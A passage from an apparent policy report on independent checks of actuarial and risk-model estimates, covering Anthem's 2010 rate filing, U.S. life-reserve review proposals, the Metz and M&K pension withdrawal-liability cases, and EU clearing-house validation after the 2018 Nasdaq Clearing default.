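| Share | 32.0% | 21.9% | 17.0% to 25.0% | 14.1% |
| Saver | 16.3% | 4.0% | −2.6% to 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Right | 29.1% | 23.2% | 17.7% to 31.3% | 13.8% |
| Tonik | 29.5% | 23.8% | 18.1% to 33.2% | 14.5% |

Anthem's first requests for Right and Tonik were within the range, even though its method was wrong. A reviewer who had checked only whether the final figures were plausible might have passed them. Axene and colleagues found the errors because they repeated the calculations.

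The revised filing asked for an average of 13.5%. Fritz (2010), in *Review of Revised Anthem Rate Filing for 2010*, accepted it and found that every plan now met the 70% test. By then more of the bills for the original period had arrived, and they showed that claims had grown by 17.2% a year, much closer to the reviewers' 16.7% than to Anthem's 19.8%. But growth had since accelerated, to 20.8% measured up to December 2009 and 22.7% up to February 2010. Anthem used 20% in its revised filing to bring claims up to the start of 2010. This was above the range the reviewers had given in May, but Fritz agreed that the new data justified it.

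The reviewers were right about the method and about the past, but their range was too low for the months that followed. Anthem's mistaken rate happened to be close to the one it later used with good reason. Success at checking a calculation is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting medical costs.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Calif. Regulators Approve Anthem Blue Cross Rate Hike of 14% to 20%* (2010) reported in late August that the new rates, averaging 14% and reaching 20% for some customers, would take effect on October 1 for nearly 600,000 policyholders. California did not require prior approval, so formally the state had only raised no objection. For its 2011 rates, Anthem would file with the department and wait 30 days for objections, then give members 30 days' notice.

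### Whether review lowers increases

The Anthem case suggests that outside review can cut a rate increase by almost half, but comparing the result with the original request overstates the review's effect. An insurer that expects a cut may ask for more than it needs. Anthem's request also contained errors that it might have had to correct anyway once critics demanded an explanation, and the effect of the actuaries is hard to separate from that of the outcry.

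Part of the saving was also temporary, because the revised filing raised the assumed further increase in each of the next two years from 8% to 10%. On those assumptions, premiums under the revised plan would be 9.5% lower than under the original plan in the first year and 6.1% lower by 2012. Anthem's expected premium for 2010 still fell from about $200 per member per month to $168, because the increase was smaller and started at least six months later.

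California extended outside review in June 2010 to the other large insurers in the individual market. In the Los Angeles Times' *Health insurers' rate hike proposals get state scrutiny* (2010), Gerald Kominski, a UCLA health policy researcher, expected the extra scrutiny to reduce rate increases because insurers would have to justify their figures. Among the first results, Aetna withdrew a 19% increase after a reviewer found substantial mathematical errors, but Blue Shield of California went ahead with increases averaging 19% to 29%.

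A better test would compare premiums over several years in states that gained the power to reject rates and similar states that did not. It would need to count insurers that asked for less because they expected a review, since this restraint never appears as a cut to a proposed rate. It would also need to allow for differences in medical costs, because a state may tighten its rules when those costs are rising fast.

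### Principle-based reserves

American regulators considered requiring an outside reviewer when they planned to base life insurers' reserves on the insurers' own experience instead of fixed formulas. The new method, principle-based reserving, covers only policies issued from 2017 onwards, and insurers could delay it for the first three years. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Reserve Review*, draft guidance for state examiners, describes up to three calculations.

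One is a reserve from a fixed formula, policy by policy. Another projects the insurer's income and payments and finds the reserve needed under a set economic path. The most demanding calculation repeats the projection under many randomly generated paths for interest rates and markets. For each path, the insurer finds the largest shortfall of assets, converted into today's money. With 1,000 paths, it ranks these shortfalls by size and averages the worst 300:

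stochastic reserve = (sum of the 300 largest shortfalls) ÷ 300

Policies that pass tests of low risk need only the formula, or the formula and the single projection.

Regulators set some of an insurer's assumptions. They prescribe the model that generates economic scenarios, and the Code of Virginia's *Valuation manual for policies issued on or after the operative date* requires prescribed assumptions for risks that an insurer can't significantly control or influence. For the remaining risks, California's law, as published by FindLaw, requires an insurer to use other credible experience where its own is insufficient. The insurer must then add a margin, which must be larger when the estimate is more uncertain. Judgements about which experience is credible, or how uncertain an estimate is, can therefore change the reserve considerably.

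Regulators limit this discretion differently for variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Since 2020, insurers have had to add to their reserves an amount calculated with prescribed assumptions about deaths and customers' behaviour. This restrains an optimistic insurer without anyone having to judge whether its assumptions are reasonable. A similar principle-based method for other annuities has been optional since January 2026 and becomes compulsory in 2029.

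### The Academy's independent review actuary

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Principles-Based Valuation Review Opinion Draft Model Regulation* (2006) would have required every life insurer using the new method to obtain an outside opinion each year. The insurer's board, or someone it designated, would hire the review actuary. The commissioner of the insurer's home state could reject the choice within 30 days if the actuary was unqualified or not independent.

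The independence tests resembled Canada's. The review actuary could not belong to the appointed actuary's consulting or audit firm, hold a material financial interest in the insurer, or have worked for the insurer in the three years before the valuation date. The review actuary had to step down after five years and could not return for another five, but another actuary at the same firm could take over.

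Whether the insurer's auditors could also do the review remained unsettled. The Academy's working group thought they should be allowed to, because they would not be checking their own work and combining the two jobs could save money. It added that a ban on auditors might lead to a ban on any consultant with other work for the insurer, which would leave too few qualified actuaries.

Under the draft, the reviewer's opinion was due after the insurer filed its annual statement. If an insurer filed on March 1, for example, it would have had to name the reviewer by the end of the previous September, and the opinion would be due by March 31. But if the reviewer found a material problem that he and the company could not resolve before the filing date, he had to notify the commissioner immediately, explain the disagreement and send the company a copy. The commissioner would then know about the dispute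 while there was still time to change the figure. This was an advantage over Canada's Guideline E-15, which has no procedure for an unresolved disagreement.

The reviewer's opinion would cover whether the methods were appropriate, the models reasonable, and the assumptions and margins supportable, but not whether the reserves were adequate. Under a draft standard from the Actuarial Standards Board, he would not normally repeat the calculations, carry out an independent analysis or validate the model. A reviewer who worked that way could easily have missed Anthem's double counting. The commissioner would receive the opinion in confidence, and the draft did not require the insurer to change its figure if the opinion was adverse.

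The proposal seems to have disappeared between 2007 and 2009, for reasons that are unclear. The American Academy of Actuaries (2007) still included a section on annual independent review in its June draft of the manual. By early 2008, regulators were discussing whether to have such a review, at least initially, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators Eye Valuation Manual* (2008). They noted that if the new method applied only to new policies, it would cover a limited amount of business in its first year. Claire (2009), a member of the group that wrote the Academy's draft, went through the manual part by part after a regulators' meeting in March 2009. She described work on opinions, reports and experience data, but no part devoted to an independent reviewer.

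### What commissioners can do now

State regulators now have a discretionary power in place of the annual review. In Virginia the insurance regulator may engage a qualified actuary, at the insurer's expense, to give an opinion on any reserve assumption or method. It may also rely on an actuary another state has engaged. If the regulator thinks an assumption must change to comply with the law or the valuation manual, it can order the change, and the insurer must adjust its reserves.

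California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, has nearly the same wording. Most other states' laws probably do too, because the valuation manual could take effect only after at least 42 of 55 American jurisdictions had adopted the 2009 model law or something substantially similar. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Standard valuation law; operative date; definitions* also lets the regulator hire another actuary, at the insurer's expense, to prepare the memorandum supporting the reserve opinion if the insurer's actuary fails to supply an acceptable one.

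The Academy's reviewer would have looked at every insurer each year, but without the power to change a reserve. A commissioner has that power but may never look at a reserve closely, so the system depends on regulators noticing which valuations need attention. A national working group of regulators helps states review principle-based reserves, and the NAIC's actuaries can test an insurer's calculations. Examinations of insurers that make substantial use of principle-based reserving must also involve a credentialed actuary. Much of this work happens after the insurer has reported its figures, as in Canada's post-release reviews.

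In an unusual arrangement, California's insurance commissioner may charge life insurers an annual fee based on their premiums, initially from $5,000 to $75,000 each, and use the money for staff and outside actuaries, according to FindLaw's copy of the section on funding. This resembles the central fund that paid pollution auditors in Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat, although California may still bill an individual insurer for its own examination.

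An outside actuary whom the commissioner hires to review reserves must declare that his firm took no part in developing them. He must disclose any financial interest in the insurers affected, but the law doesn't require him to sell it. He may work despite a conflict of interest if it does not impair his fairness and all the clients concerned know about it and agree. The rules are looser than the Academy's draft in this respect, perhaps because the state, not the insurer, chooses him.

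### Outside and employed actuaries

Virginia's law defines "engage" to include both employment and contracting, so the reviewing actuary can be an outside contractor or a member of the regulator's staff. Either way, the actuary works for the regulator. This matters because an outside consultant hired by the insurer may depend on the insurer more than a salaried state actuary does.

It is hard to tell whether an insurer gets more accurate reserves from an outside actuary than from one of its employees. Each reserve can be compared with the claims the insurer eventually paid, but reserves are supposed to include a margin, so one that turns out too high may reflect caution and not a mistake. Insurers also choose which kind of actuary to use. If small companies without actuaries of their own tend to hire consultants, and have less data from which to estimate claims, the consultants' reserves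 could look less accurate even if their work was just as good.

Comparing reviewers would be easier, since a regulator could randomly assign filings to staff or outside actuaries and count the errors each group found. California's rule for long-term care insurance allows both kinds of reviewer but generally lets the insurer choose, and an insurer with a weak case may well pick the kind it expects to be more lenient.

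## American pension plans and the date by which an actuary must choose assumptions

When an employer leaves a multiemployer pension plan in the United States, federal law has the plan's actuary choose the estimates used to calculate the employer's bill. This role differs from that of the reviewing actuaries in Canada and the American states, who check estimates that someone else has made. For several years, the courts disagreed about how late the plan's actuary could choose the estimates. The Supreme Court settled most of that question in May 2026.

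### The cost of leaving a plan

A multiemployer plan pays pensions to the workers of many employers under agreements with a union. The employers pay into one fund, and a worker who moves between them keeps adding to the same pension. Most of these plans are in industries where hundreds or thousands of small employers go in and out of business, as Childs (2024) noted in *Trustees of the IAM National Pension Fund v. M&K Employee Solutions*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington.

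Pooling causes trouble when a plan has promised more than it can pay. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) as originally enacted in 1974, an employer that left an underfunded plan could be charged only if the plan ended within the next five years, and the charge could not exceed 30% of the employer's net worth. Each departure left the remaining employers with a larger share of the shortfall, which gave them a reason to leave too.

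Congress responded in 1980 by making employers that leave a plan pay withdrawal liability, a share of the plan's unfunded vested benefits. Vested benefits are pensions that workers have earned and keep even if they change jobs.

unfunded vested benefits = present value of vested benefits − value of the plan's assets

The law offers several ways to divide this shortfall among employers. One uses each employer's share of all contributions to the plan over certain five-year periods.

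The plan calculates the shortfall as of a measurement date, the last day of the plan year before the year in which the employer leaves. If an employer leaves in November 2026 and the plan uses calendar years, the measurement date is December 31, 2025. The plan uses its assets and list of members as of that day, even though the employer kept contributing for another ten months.

### The best-estimate rule

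To value the benefits, the actuary has to assume how long members will live, when they will retire and, above all, what discount rate to use. ERISA requires these assumptions to be reasonable in the aggregate and together offer the actuary's best estimate. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures pension plans, can prescribe assumptions instead. Otherwise the actuary chooses them, and the Supreme Court said in 2026 that ERISA "imposes few substantive requirements" on that choice (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Gives Pension Actuaries Exit Bill Flexibility*, 2026).

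The rule requires a discount rate to be reasonable and to be the actuary's best estimate. Many rates may be reasonable for the same plan, but an actuary can have only one best estimate. An outsider can test whether a rate is reasonable by comparing it with the plan's investments and with other forecasts. It is much harder to test whether the actuary believes the rate is her best estimate.

An employer that objects must go to arbitration before it can go to court. The arbitrator must presume the plan's figure is correct unless the employer shows it is more likely than not that the assumptions were unreasonable in the aggregate or that the actuary made a significant error in applying them. An actuary who picks a rate near the bottom of the reasonable range is therefore fairly safe, unless the employer shows that someone else chose the rate.

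### Whether the actuary is neutral

The Supreme Court considered the trustees' interests in 1993, after a California company called Concrete Pipe stopped contributing to a construction workers' plan and received a bill for $268,168.81. The union had selected half of the plan's trustees, and three contractors' associations had selected the other half. Concrete Pipe had never belonged to any of these associations.

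In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Souter listed several reasons why trustees might want a high bill. They have a legal duty to the plan, and a larger payment helps its members. If their own past decisions caused the shortfall, the payment may protect them from personal liability. Trustees appointed by employers may also favour the companies that still contribute over the one that is leaving, because a high charge on a departing competitor reduces what those companies will have to pay later.

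The court did not think this made the system unconstitutional. Trustees who send a bill are enforcing a claim, much as a prosecutor does, and due process requires neutrality from the person who decides the dispute, here the arbitrator. Concrete Pipe also argued that the arbitrator could not be neutral if he had to presume the plan's figures correct. For the actuarial figures, the court reasoned that actuaries were "not, like the trustees, vulnerable to suggestions of bias or its appearance", because they were trained professionals subject to regulatory standards.

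The American Academy of Actuaries' *Shepley et al. v. New Coleman Holdings Inc. et al* (1998), a court brief, explains that a pension actuary needs a licence from a federal Joint Board, which has its own rules of conduct. ERISA also requires the actuary to certify that the assumptions are reasonable. Donald Grubbs, speaking in a discussion that the Society of Actuaries published, thought this had given the actuary "more backbone".

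However, the trustees choose the actuary, pay her and can replace her. In *Huber v. Casablanca Industries* (1990), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia found that a withdrawal charge was not the actuary's best estimate, because there was evidence that trustees had pressed him to revise his first calculation. The court observed that an actuary "selected and paid by the trustees" may be biased in the plan's favour, according to a later ruling quoted on Syfert's page for *Ray Huber v. Casablanca Indus., Inc*. The Supreme Court cited *Huber* in a footnote in *Concrete Pipe* as a case of decisive influence over an actuary, and evidently regarded it as an exception.

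One example doesn't show how common such pressure is. The pressure in *Huber* was discovered because the actuary had already produced a figure that the trustees disliked. If an actuary knows what the trustees want and chooses accordingly the first time, there is no earlier calculation for the employer to find. The Gujarat experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt that professional duties alone are enough, although its auditors worked under a different system of professional discipline.

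### Metz and the case for an early choice

Metz Culinary Management left the National Retirement Fund on May 16, 2014, so its measurement date was December 31, 2013. For several years the fund's actuary, Buck Consultants, had used a discount rate of 7.25% to calculate withdrawal liability. At that rate Metz would have owed $254,644. But the fund's trustees had replaced Buck with Horizon Actuarial Services in October 2013, and in June 2014 Horizon told them it was reducing the rate to about 3.25%. The new rate raised Metz's bill to $997,734.

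The arbitrator ruled for Metz, and a district court ruled for the fund. In *The National Retirement Fund, et al. v. Metz Culinary Management, Inc*, Winter (2020), writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, restored the lower bill. He held that the bill must be based on the assumptions in effect on the measurement date. If the actuary has not changed them by then, the previous year's assumptions still apply.

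Winter reasoned partly from fair notice. One section of the law generally forbids a plan to apply a new rule on withdrawal liability to an employer that left before the plan adopted it. Winter admitted that this section does not define a plan rule, and that the section on actuarial assumptions does not specifically address retroactive changes. He still thought a retroactive discount rate was inconsistent with what Congress intended. Employers also have a right to request an estimate of what they would owe if they left, along with the assumptions behind it. He considered that right worthless if a plan could change the interest rate at any time.

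His other concern was manipulation. Once the year has ended, trustees may know which employers have left and can press the actuary to charge those employers more, and replace an actuary who refuses. Winter did not find that this had happened to Buck, and his opinion gives no reason for the change of firm. In Canada, an insurer's appointed actuary who was replaced for refusing would have to explain why to the regulator in writing.

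### M&K and the case for a late choice

The next dispute involved the IAM National Pension Fund, a plan for members of a machinists' union. In November 2017 its actuary, Cheiron, valued the fund's shortfall for the 2016 plan year at $448,099,164, using a discount rate of 7.5%. The next measurement date was December 31, 2017. On January 24, 2018, Cheiron met the trustees to review its assumptions, and then lowered the discount rate for withdrawal liability to 6.5%. M&K Employee Solutions, which supplied workers to truck dealerships, completed its withdrawal later that year. Three other employers also left in 2018 and received bills based on the new assumptions.

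| | Metz | M&K |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement date | December 31, 2013 | December 31, 2017 |
| New rate chosen | June 2014 | January 2018 |
| Employer left | May 2014, before the change | Later in 2018, after the change |
| Discount rate | 7.25%, then about 3.25% | 7.5%, then 6.5% |
| Bill on old assumptions | $254,644 | about $1.8 million |
| Bill on new assumptions | $997,734 | $6,158,482 |

Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point made M&K's bill about 3.4 times what it would have been on the old assumptions. The effect is so large because the shortfall is the difference between two much bigger numbers. Suppose a plan holds $9.5 billion and must make a single payment of $23.8 billion in twelve years. At 7.5%, the payment is worth $10 billion today, and the plan is $500 million short. At 6.5%, it is worth $11.2 billion, and the plan is $1.7 billion short. The value of the payment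 rises by 12%, but the shortfall more than triples. If the plan held only $5 billion, the same change of rate would increase the shortfall by about 24%. The choice of rate therefore has the largest proportional effect on employers leaving a plan that is nearly fully funded.

The discount rate may not explain the whole increase in M&K's bill. Childs recorded that Cheiron also added a 4% allowance for administrative expenses and changed how it valued the plan's assets. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Clarifies Timing Rules for Actuarial Assumptions* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, attributes the difference to the rate alone. According to another law firm, Troutman (2026), the whole plan's shortfall would have been $500 million under the employers' position and $3 billion under the plan's. M&K's bill grew proportionally less than that, presumably because the plan did not charge each employer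 a fixed percentage of the total.

Arbitrators ruled for all four employers, but the district courts overturned the awards, and Childs agreed with them. In her view, "as of" the measurement date means that the calculation reflects what was known on that day. The actuary may choose the assumptions later, provided they rest on knowledge available up to the measurement date. Requiring the actuary to choose before the close of business on December 31 would conflict with the actuary's duty to give a best estimate as of that same day.

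The best argument for letting an actuary choose assumptions after the year ends is that she may need time to collect the asset values, compare the plan's experience with her earlier assumptions, and look at new forecasts for investment returns. *U.S. Supreme Court clarifies when withdrawal liability assumptions may be adopted* (2026), by Milliman, an actuarial firm that took part in the case, describes such later reviews as common. If the IAM fund had been limited to assumptions already in use on December 31, 2017, it would have valued its end-of-2017 position with a rate that Cheiron had used for the year before.

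### The Supreme Court's ruling

The Supreme Court agreed in June 2025 to resolve the conflict between the two appeals courts and heard argument on January 20, 2026. On May 21 it ruled unanimously for the IAM fund. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the measurement date fixes the data, such as the number of members and the value of the assets. She reasoned that assumptions are tools for making predictions from the data, not facts that exist on a particular day. Congress included limits on timing elsewhere in the pension law but set no deadline in the section on assumptions, and the court presumed that the omission was intentional.

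Jackson also rejected Winter's argument from the section on retroactive plan rules, holding that the section does not apply to actuarial assumptions. She wrote that the employers' preferred deadline "does nothing to address these concerns" about manipulation, because trustees and actuaries could just as easily choose an inflated assumption before the measurement date. An employer that suspects an assumption is inflated can challenge it in arbitration.

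The Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether an actuary who chooses assumptions after the measurement date must rely only on information available by that date. Childs had allowed late choices only on that condition. According to the docket for *M&K Employee Solutions v. Trustees of the IAM National Pension Fund*, the Court had amended its question three days after taking the case, so that it referred only to assumptions "based on information available as of" the end of the year.

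Suppose share prices collapse in February, forecasters change their views of future returns, and an actuary chooses a discount rate in April. Under Childs's rule she must choose the rate she would have thought best on December 31. That is hard to do honestly once she knows about the collapse, and harder for anyone else to check. An arbitrator could compare her rate with forecasts published before the end of the year, but those usually cover a range, and she could defend a rate near one end of it without mentioning February. If she may use later information, her rate can reflect what she believes in April. But the plan would then combine December's asset values with April's expectations, and trustees could gain by waiting to see how markets move.

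The actuarial profession had an interest in the outcome. Four firms, including Cheiron and Horizon, filed a joint brief with the Supreme Court. Their evidence is valuable because they know how actuaries do this work. But trustees of such plans hire these firms, and Cheiron had chosen the assumptions in M&K and Horizon those in Metz.

### What a deadline would prevent

Jackson was right that a deadline would not stop a plan from choosing a low discount rate, but she may have given too little weight to what trustees learn after the deadline. When a plan sets its rate in advance, it may not know which employers will leave the next year and be charged at that rate, but if it waits until June, it can see who has already left. In Metz, Horizon announced the new rate after the employer had left, so the employer could no longer avoid the higher charge by staying.

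M&K, by contrast, completed its withdrawal after the IAM fund changed its rate in January 2018, so it could in principle have asked for a new estimate before it left. But two of its three operations had already stopped contributing in 2017, so the trustees may well have expected the third to follow.

Congress could adopt a narrower rule by extending to assumptions the limit it already places on plan rules. A plan could then not charge an employer using an assumption adopted after the employer had left, unless the employer agreed. Under this rule, Metz would have paid the lower bill and M&K the higher one, and actuaries could still study the year-end figures before choosing assumptions. However, an employer leaving in early January would pay on the previous year's assumptions even if they were plainly out of date, and some employers would probably time their departures to take advantage of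 this.

Without such a rule, employers can't rely much on the estimates they request. Bloomberg Government's *Pension Exit Costs Are a Moving Target After Supreme Court Ruling* (2026) warns them not to assume that a figure they receive before leaving a plan will still apply afterwards. A company deciding whether to close a factory may have to calculate the cost at several discount rates because the actuary has not yet chosen one.

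### Using the same rate for other purposes

In *Concrete Pipe* (1993), the Supreme Court discussed another safeguard, which does not depend on timing. A plan needs a discount rate to calculate both the charge on a departing employer and the amount its continuing employers must contribute each year. If it uses the same rate for both, a low rate increases the charge but also makes it harder for the plan to meet its minimum funding requirement, so trustees who overcharge a departing employer would impose a cost on the employers that remain. The Court suggested that using different assumptions for different purposes could be attacked as presumptively unreasonable.

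This safeguard is attractive because nobody has to judge what the trustees intended or what the actuary believed. German banks, by contrast, gained from a low estimate of default risk and had no offsetting reason to report a high one. The safeguard disappears when a plan uses one rate for withdrawal liability and another for contributions. In Metz, Horizon appeared from the records to have lowered only the rate for withdrawal liability. Winter noted that, if so, the change had raised the bill for departing employers without changing what the others contributed.

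There is a serious argument for separate discount rates. If investments do badly, the plan can ask an employer that stays for more money, but one that has left has usually paid its final bill. The plan takes over the risk that the departed employer used to share, and a lower discount rate is one way to charge for it. However, the statute requires the actuary's best estimate of what the plan will experience. One employer's departure does not by itself change what the plan's investments are likely to earn, so a charge for risk is hard to describe as a better estimate of the return.

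The 2026 ruling did not forbid separate discount rates. Jackson raised the possibility that actuaries would use "intentionally low discount rates for withdrawal liability but high discount rates for other purposes" (quoted in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *SCOTUS*, 2026), and said employers could challenge this in arbitration too.

### Challenging the actuary after the bill arrives

The main check on the actuary comes after the plan has used her estimate. An employer must pay the bill while disputing it, because a long arbitration could otherwise leave the plan short of money. The employer can hire its own actuary, but that actuary can only give evidence, and the arbitrator must start by presuming that the plan's figure is right.

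Withholding payment while disputing a charge is expensive. One of the M&K companies disputed a charge of about $6.1 million and did not make the interim payments. Interest and damages raised the judgment against it and its affiliates to $11.4 million, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Offers Key Lessons for Employers on Multiemployer Pension Liability* (2026). In July 2026 the appeals court in Washington upheld most of that judgment but told the lower court to recalculate some of the interest and damages, Law360 reported in *DC Circuit Nixes Part Of IAM Fund's $13M Liability Win*.

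Arbitrators can correct a bad assumption, but in these cases they reduced the charges for other reasons. In *Concrete Pipe* the arbitrator cut the bill to $190,465.57 even though the company had failed to show that the actuary's assumptions were unreasonable. The arbitrators in Metz and M&K ruled on timing, so they did not have to decide the right discount rate. After the Supreme Court's ruling, employers will more often have to challenge the rate itself.

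Deciding whether an assumption was the actuary's best estimate will require evidence about how the actuary reached it. In *M&K*, the two sides disagreed about what happened at the January 2018 meeting between Cheiron and the trustees and how it affected the assumptions. Judge Childs declined to speculate, because no one had properly established the facts and the appeal did not depend on them. The Supreme Court did not need to resolve the dispute either to decide the question of timing. If the trustees only listened to Cheiron's advice, the new rate may well have been its best estimate. If they asked for a lower rate and Cheiron supplied one, the case would look more like *Huber*.

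## Clearing houses and banks that must have risk models validated before use

European clearing houses may not adopt a significant change to a risk model until public authorities have validated it. Banks that want to set their capital with their own estimates of default also need a supervisor's approval first. These checks come earlier than the review of an American pension actuary's estimate, where an employer that disputes the estimate has to pay before the dispute is resolved.

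### How a clearing house works

A clearing house, or central counterparty in European law, stands between the two sides of a trade. If one firm agrees to sell next year's electricity to another at a fixed price, the clearing house buys from the seller and sells to the buyer. Each firm relies on the clearing house rather than on a trading partner it may know little about. The clearing house loses on one side what it gains on the other, so price changes don't cause it a net loss as long as everyone pays.

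If a member stops paying, the clearing house has to sell or offset that member's position, and prices may move further against the position during the few days this takes. The clearing house therefore collects collateral from members in advance, called margin, to cover the likely loss. Members also pay into a default fund, which covers losses that exceed the margin.

The clearing house calculates the margin with its own model. If the model's estimate of the largest plausible price change over two days is €4 per megawatt-hour, a member that has bought 100,000 megawatt-hours must provide €400,000. Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial supervisor, explains that EU law sets a minimum level of coverage rather than a margin for each product. The minimum in that case was 99% of movements in members' exposures, and the clearing house must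 judge whether a product needs more.

A clearing house has a reason to keep margins low, since traders may prefer a cheaper competitor. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that some observers think competitive pressure sometimes affects margins. Each member would like a low margin on its own positions but high margins on everyone else's, because members share the losses if another member defaults.

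### Two validations under Article 49

The EU regulates clearing houses mainly through EMIR, a regulation adopted in 2012. Article 49 originally required a clearing house to "obtain independent validation" of its models. The clearing house also had to obtain validation from its national supervisor and from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, before adopting any significant change to its models or their parameters. In the British version of the article, the Bank of England has taken over the role of both authorities.

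The article doesn't define who counts as independent. An employee who didn't help build the model might qualify, as under Canada's new model-risk guideline, which expressly allows internal reviewers. The authorities' check is clearly external, because the clearing house doesn't choose them and can't replace them.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2012) requires a comprehensive validation of a clearing house's models at least once a year, in its chapter *Review of models, stress testing and back testing*. The clearing house must also back-test its margins at least daily, comparing the losses the model allowed for with the price changes that followed. ESMA (2023) describes these tests as evidence for validation, both in periodic reviews and when a clearing house applies for a significant change. Validation also covers the evidence the developers used and whether the model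 is appropriate.

### Which changes need approval

The EMIR 3 reform, in force since December 24, 2024, shortened the authorities' timelines and introduced an accelerated procedure. According to ESMA's *Draft RTS (under Article 49(5) of EMIR) on the conditions* (2025), significant changes still go through the full procedure, and others go through the accelerated one. A change is significant if it meets any of the nine conditions listed in the law.

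| What the clearing house changes | When the change is significant |
|---|---|
| Any model or parameter | Its total resources (margin, default fund and its own capital at risk) rise or fall significantly |
| The structure of the margin model | Always |
| A component of the margin model | The model's total output rises or falls significantly |
| Offsets between related products | The total margin on those products rises or falls significantly |
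| Stress scenarios for the default fund | A fund, or one member's contribution, rises or falls significantly |
| The method for liquidity risk | The estimated need for cash rises or falls significantly |
| The method for concentration risk | The exposure to one counterparty rises or falls significantly |
| The valuation of collateral | The total value of collateral rises or falls significantly |
| Anything else | It could materially affect the clearing house's overall risk |

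ESMA had to define "significant" in numbers for seven of these conditions. It proposed percentages based on more than ten years of validation experience and received seven responses. The clearing houses said the thresholds were too low and that most changes would have to go through the full procedure. ISDA (2025), the trade association for derivatives markets, said it needed more information to understand the reasons for the figures. ESMA published its final draft in October 2025, and the European Commission then had three months to decide whether to adopt it.

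The clearing house is the first to decide whether its change is significant, and it has an interest in choosing the quicker procedure. Numerical thresholds limit its discretion, but unless the authorities add successive changes together, it could stay below the thresholds by dividing one large change into several small ones.

A third group of changes needs no validation. If the approved method produces a new parameter, for example in a regular recalibration, the clearing house may use it. Suppose an approved model sets margins from the price changes of the past twelve months. After a calm year, the margin may fall from €4 to €2.50 without anyone approving the lower figure. The exemption is hard to avoid, because a model that needed approval each time prices changed would soon be out of date. But it means that the authorities approve a method whose estimates can change a lot afterwards.

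### The default at Nasdaq Clearing

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. He traded through Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm and was the only private individual among the members of its commodities market. On September 10, 2018, prices moved sharply apart. Business Standard reported that heavy rain lowered prices in the Nordic region, which depends on hydroelectric power, while a jump in the cost of carbon raised German prices. Aas couldn't pay the extra margin that Nasdaq demanded, and at 8:20 the next morning Nasdaq declared him in default.

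Nasdaq invited four members to bid in a closed auction. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided. Nasdaq's own capital absorbed the first €7 million, and the default fund for commodities paid the rest. The other members then had to replace about 68% of their previous contributions within days. Nasdaq later paid them around €20 million and put their final losses at SEK 250 million to SEK 350 million, or roughly €24 million to €33 million at the exchange rate it used in 2018.

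Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), a set of answers for members, put the position at less than 5% of all the initial margin in the commodities service, yet it used up about two thirds of the default fund. BIS contrasts this with the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008, when unwinding Lehman's portfolio of interest rate swaps at a London clearing house, with a face value of $9 trillion, used only about a third of the margin.

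### What the margin model assumed

Nasdaq had set the margin to cover a change of about €4 in the gap between German and Nordic prices for the following year. On September 10 the gap widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and 99% of daily changes had been below €1, so Nasdaq could reasonably say that the margin covered a far larger change than any it had seen. It called the movement "a true 'Black Swan' event".

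Varma's *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default* quotes Nasdaq as saying that its model covered at least 99.2% of two-day price changes over the previous twelve months, and that it then added a 25% buffer. According to BIS, Nasdaq also gave Aas a 50% discount because it assumed that German and Nordic prices would continue to move together.

An invented example shows how much this discount matters. Suppose that 99.2% of two-day price changes in each market were no larger than €3.20. The buffer raises the margin to €4 for the German contract and €4 for the Nordic one:

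margin on the pair = (€4 + €4) × (1 − 50%) = €4

Suppose the German price rises by €2.78 and the Nordic price falls by €2.78. Neither change is larger than the model allowed for in its own market, but a trader who bet on the gap narrowing loses €5.56. Without the discount, his margin of €8 would have covered the loss. If Nasdaq's actual figure of €4 already included the discount, Aas's margin on September 10 would also have covered his loss without it, at least before the cost of selling his position.

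The other weakness concerned that cost. BIS found that Nasdaq had required no additional margin even though Aas held a large share of a Nordic power market that had been shrinking for a decade. A trader can usually sell a small position near the last market price, but when a clearing house has to sell a very large one, the few possible buyers know that it is in a hurry and bid less. On a position of 20 million megawatt-hours, a price €3 per megawatt-hour worse than the market adds €60 million to the loss, even if the model predicted the market price perfectly.

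### What validation could have caught

A back test would probably not have revealed the problem with the discount. Two consecutive days of record moves would have changed the gap by €3.20, within the €4 that Nasdaq covered in September 2018. A validator who compared that €4 with seven years of price changes would have found no failures. To doubt the discount, the validator would have had to ask why the two prices moved together and whether rain in Scandinavia and the cost of carbon could push them apart at the same time.

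The lack of a charge for large positions was easier to spot. Spotting it didn't require predicting an unprecedented price change, and clearing houses already had international guidance to consider how easily they could sell a position. A validator could have asked how many members would bid for the largest portfolio, and at what discount.

*Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches*, an article on Risk.net, points to another possible warning in public disclosures, which showed 49 cases, as of the end of September 2018, in which members' margins were too small. If the 49 breaches cover a whole year, they are not obviously too many. A model that covers 99.2% of price changes should fall short on about two trading days a year for each account, and Nasdaq's commodities market had 166 members.

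After the default, Nasdaq announced that it was hiring a third party to help validate its margin models and risk processes. Finansinspektionen opened its own investigation into the commodities model in December 2018. Its closing decision, *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021), reports deficiencies in the calculation of margins and the size of the default fund. The supervisor imposed no penalty, because Nasdaq had submitted a plan to correct them. The supervisor said it would follow up partly through Article 49 validation.

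The three-page decision doesn't say what the deficiencies were, or whether earlier validation had examined the discount or the lack of a charge for large positions. We can't tell whether the validators overlooked these assumptions or considered them and found them acceptable. Finansinspektionen was investigating a model it had approved, so it had some reason not to dwell on that approval. An inquiry by another authority might have explained more.

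### The supervisor's other findings

In January 2021, Finansinspektionen issued Nasdaq a warning and a fine of SEK 300 million for different failures. Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), the administrative court of appeal, reduced the fine to SEK 250 million and upheld the rest of the decision.

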